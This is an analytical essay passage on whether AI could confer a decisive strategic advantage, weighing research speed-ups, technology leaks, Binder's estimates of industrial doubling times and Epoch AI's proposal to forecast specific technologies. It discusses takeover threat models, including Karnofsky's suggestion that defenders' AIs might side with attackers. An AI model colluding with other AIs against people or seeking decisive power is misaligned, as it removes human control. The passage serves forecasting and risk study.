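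A thousandfold speed-up would produce a 999-year lead after one year, but a much smaller lead might be enough to win. An air force with the aircraft of 1945 would easily have beaten one with the aircraft of 1936, a gap of nine years, although war made progress unusually fast in that period. So an AI could still gain a decisive advantage even if slow experiments ruled out a thousandfold speed-up.

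The example assumes smooth progress. If a new weapon needed three one-year tests in a row, the fast developer would not have it after two years, however far ahead it was in other fields. Its rivals would also have time to respond.

Rivals can also narrow a lead by acquiring the leader's technology. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) sets out the objection that technology spreads through trade and theft, so rivals stay close behind and can form coalitions against the leader. The table shows how the lead in the example changes if the slow developer copies everything its rival knew a year or a month earlier, or has its own AI to speed up its research.

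| Situation | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer ten times faster, no leaks | 9 years | 18 years |
| The other developer works at five times the normal pace | 5 years | 10 years |
| The slow developer copies everything after a year | 9 years | 10 years |
| The slow developer copies everything after a month | 10 months | 10 months |

Kokotajlo argued that a leader could keep its discoveries secret, and that a three-year lead could be decisive if AI made technology advance 10 times faster, as could a lead of about four months if it advanced 100 times faster. Either lead would be worth thirty years of progress at the old pace. The argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the original post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

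A developer must also manufacture what it has designed. Binder used American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any new technology. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival, including four times as many weapons.

Growth would begin more slowly, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time. A two-year head start during that period would bring at most about 40 percent more electricity. A developer could therefore be many years ahead in research before it was far ahead in factories or weapons. This delay would matter less for an advantage based on software, which a developer can copy immediately.

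Defenders would have AI too, and people would initially own nearly all the world's factories, laboratories and weapons. Defenders could use AI to fix flaws in their software before anyone exploited them, but they would have to install the fixes everywhere, while an attacker might need only one gap. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power would not protect people if the defenders' AIs sided with the attackers. It is a large assumption that they would, since AIs from competing developers might have conflicting goals.

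### One technology at a time

Much of this disagreement is about how many experiments a particular technology would need, a number few people have tried to estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that, within a year or two, a vast population of superhuman AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. The article calls it plausible that automated research would quickly make AI much more capable, but it objects that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be and not about how difficult the technologies are.

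One proposal is to choose a technology and define it precisely, then specify how many AIs there are, how capable and fast they are, and what equipment they control. Researchers would then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Varying the assumptions would show which ones affect the estimate most. Economic growth is a poor substitute for such estimates, because an economy could become a hundred times larger without anyone learning whether a given weapon was possible.

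Such forecasts have sometimes worked. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket reached it. Epoch AI concedes that successes like this are easier to remember than the failures. Tsiolkovsky also only showed that spaceflight was possible, which is easier than predicting how many rockets would fail before one succeeded.

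Nobody knows how a superintelligence would think, so it is hard to estimate what one could do. Epoch AI therefore begins with a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, the disagreement would narrow to which further abilities would make it possible.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example of this kind of work, Binder's estimate of how fast a solar power system could grow. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder starts from the time a system takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day reaches that point in ten days. This time would limit how fast an economy powered entirely by such panels could grow, even if nothing else did.

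Binder's panels are thin plastic films designed to last one year instead of 25, which saves most of the material. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. If that energy were the only limit, the system could double in about a week. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and including the time for manufacturing and construction raises it to 16. Even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain, all four of Binder's designs could double in ten days to a month.

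These figures are much faster than his estimate for electricity in today's economy because they assume abundant robot workers and decades of engineering advances. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about the production of robots and computer chips. According to the forum post introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The analyses also cover only part of what Epoch AI proposed, since Binder did not estimate how long a given number of AIs would take to invent and test the system.

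Some of the testing would be slow. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown one working for only hundreds of hours. A year-long test would take longer than the system would need to double twenty times. Binder notes that simpler catalysts would reduce the batteries' efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent, so a builder could start with those while running the longer test.
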